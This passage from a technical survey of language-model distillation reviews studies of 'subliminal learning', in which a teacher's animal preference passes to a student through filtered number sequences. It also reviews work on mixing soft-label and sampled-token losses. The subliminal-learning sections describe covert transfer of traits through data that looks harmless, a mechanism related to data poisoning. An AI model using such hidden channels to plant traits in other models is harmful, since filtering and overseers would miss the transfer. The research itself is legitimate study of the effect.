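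*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports a much larger comparison using the small Pythia models, whose developers released versions that differ in controlled ways. The students trained on filtered number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal. The table shows the share of students that preferred the animal more than every control student did, and the typical increase in those students' probability of naming it.

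| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The theorem requires the student to start distillation from the weights the teacher had before it learned its preference, and only the first row meets this condition. Transfer also occurs in the other rows, but it is mostly weak, and the strongest cases often came after training long enough to reduce the student's general language ability.

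The numbers also carried a crude version of a soft label. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number opened the teacher's sequences, then drew random numbers with the same frequencies, in no meaningful order. Pythia students trained on these sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, while students from OLMo, another family of models, kept 5% to 36%.

With real soft labels, however, Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed between models with different initial weights, pretraining data and sizes. Their on-policy distillation experiments used ordinary text, and teachers that shared the student's base model had no consistent advantage. In a separate set of larger models, transfer occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

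A teacher that prefers bears gives "bear" a little more probability in many places, and a soft label shows the student that probability even when the word never appears in the text. In its abstract, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* treats transfer through full distributions as expected and transfer through sampled tokens as the puzzle. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer within the same model dropped sharply but didn't vanish, while transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million one almost disappeared. Much of the transfer between different models therefore looks like ordinary distillation of a visible preference, and the theorem is needed only to explain the transfer that remains within the same model.

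Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both transferred less at higher ranks and not at all when all the weights were trained. Tang and colleagues did find transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent, although this optimizer needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. The claim in Nief and colleagues' title is therefore too strong, but their results show that the effect can be fragile. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, between training and testing often removed it.

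### Sampled tokens and full distributions together

Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026) found in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* that adding samples to soft labels can help, even though soft labels carry much more information. They trained students on text written by the teacher, with a loss that mixes the soft-label loss and the hard-label loss on the token the teacher sampled. The table gives average scores over four reasoning benchmarks.

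| Training | Llama, 8 billion to 1 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion to 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens only | 16.42 | 52.45 |
| Full distributions only | 23.25 | 51.87 |
| Fixed mixture of the two | 24.23 | 53.56 |
| Mixture with an extra penalty for risky tokens | 26.27 | 55.16 |

The mixture made the student worse at imitating the teacher on the teacher's own text. It helped in use, when the student continues its own text and its early mistakes lead it into contexts it never met in training. This gap between training and use is called exposure bias, and Wang and colleagues found that it shrank by more than the training fit worsened.

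They explain this with two kinds of positions. At a "bridge", such as the plus sign in a derivation, the next token has to be right because a mistake ruins what follows. At a "garden", several tokens would work, such as "great" or "excellent". Training on sampled tokens pushes the student to concentrate its probability, which is safer at bridges, while training on full distributions preserves variety at gardens.

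They define the risk of a token as the extra imitation error that would follow if the teacher were forced to write that token at that point and then continued normally. They prove an upper bound on exposure bias that weights each mismatch between student and teacher by this risk, and argue that some mixture of the two losses gives a smaller bound than either loss alone. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller bias, so the measurements support the argument more than the theorem does.

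Another puzzle is that sampled tokens follow the teacher's distribution on average, so with unlimited text they would only add noise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to finite data and limited capacity as possible explanations.

In practice, a large student can partly memorize the sampled tokens, which makes its predictions sharper than the teacher's. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, an equal mixture of the soft label and a sampled token gives a target of 0.85 and 0.15 in 70% of cases and 0.35 and 0.65 in the other 30%. A student that fit every target would have an average entropy of 0.49 nats, compared with 0.61 for the teacher. Wang and colleagues did find that students trained on the mixture had an entropy between those of students trained on soft labels alone and on sampled tokens alone.

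Sharpness alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, since changing the temperature or adding a general regularizer did not consistently match the mixture. Reversing the rule, so that sampled tokens counted most where the teacher was unsure, hurt performance. This is the best support for the bridge-and-garden account because it shows that the location of the sharpening matters.

The fixed mixture also scored 1.43% higher on average than on-policy distillation, using roughly a tenth of the compute per training step. The comparison covers only one pair of Qwen models. The two methods can be combined, because the mixture changes the targets while on-policy distillation changes the text. Adding sampled tokens to on-policy distillation improved its results on both reasoning and code.
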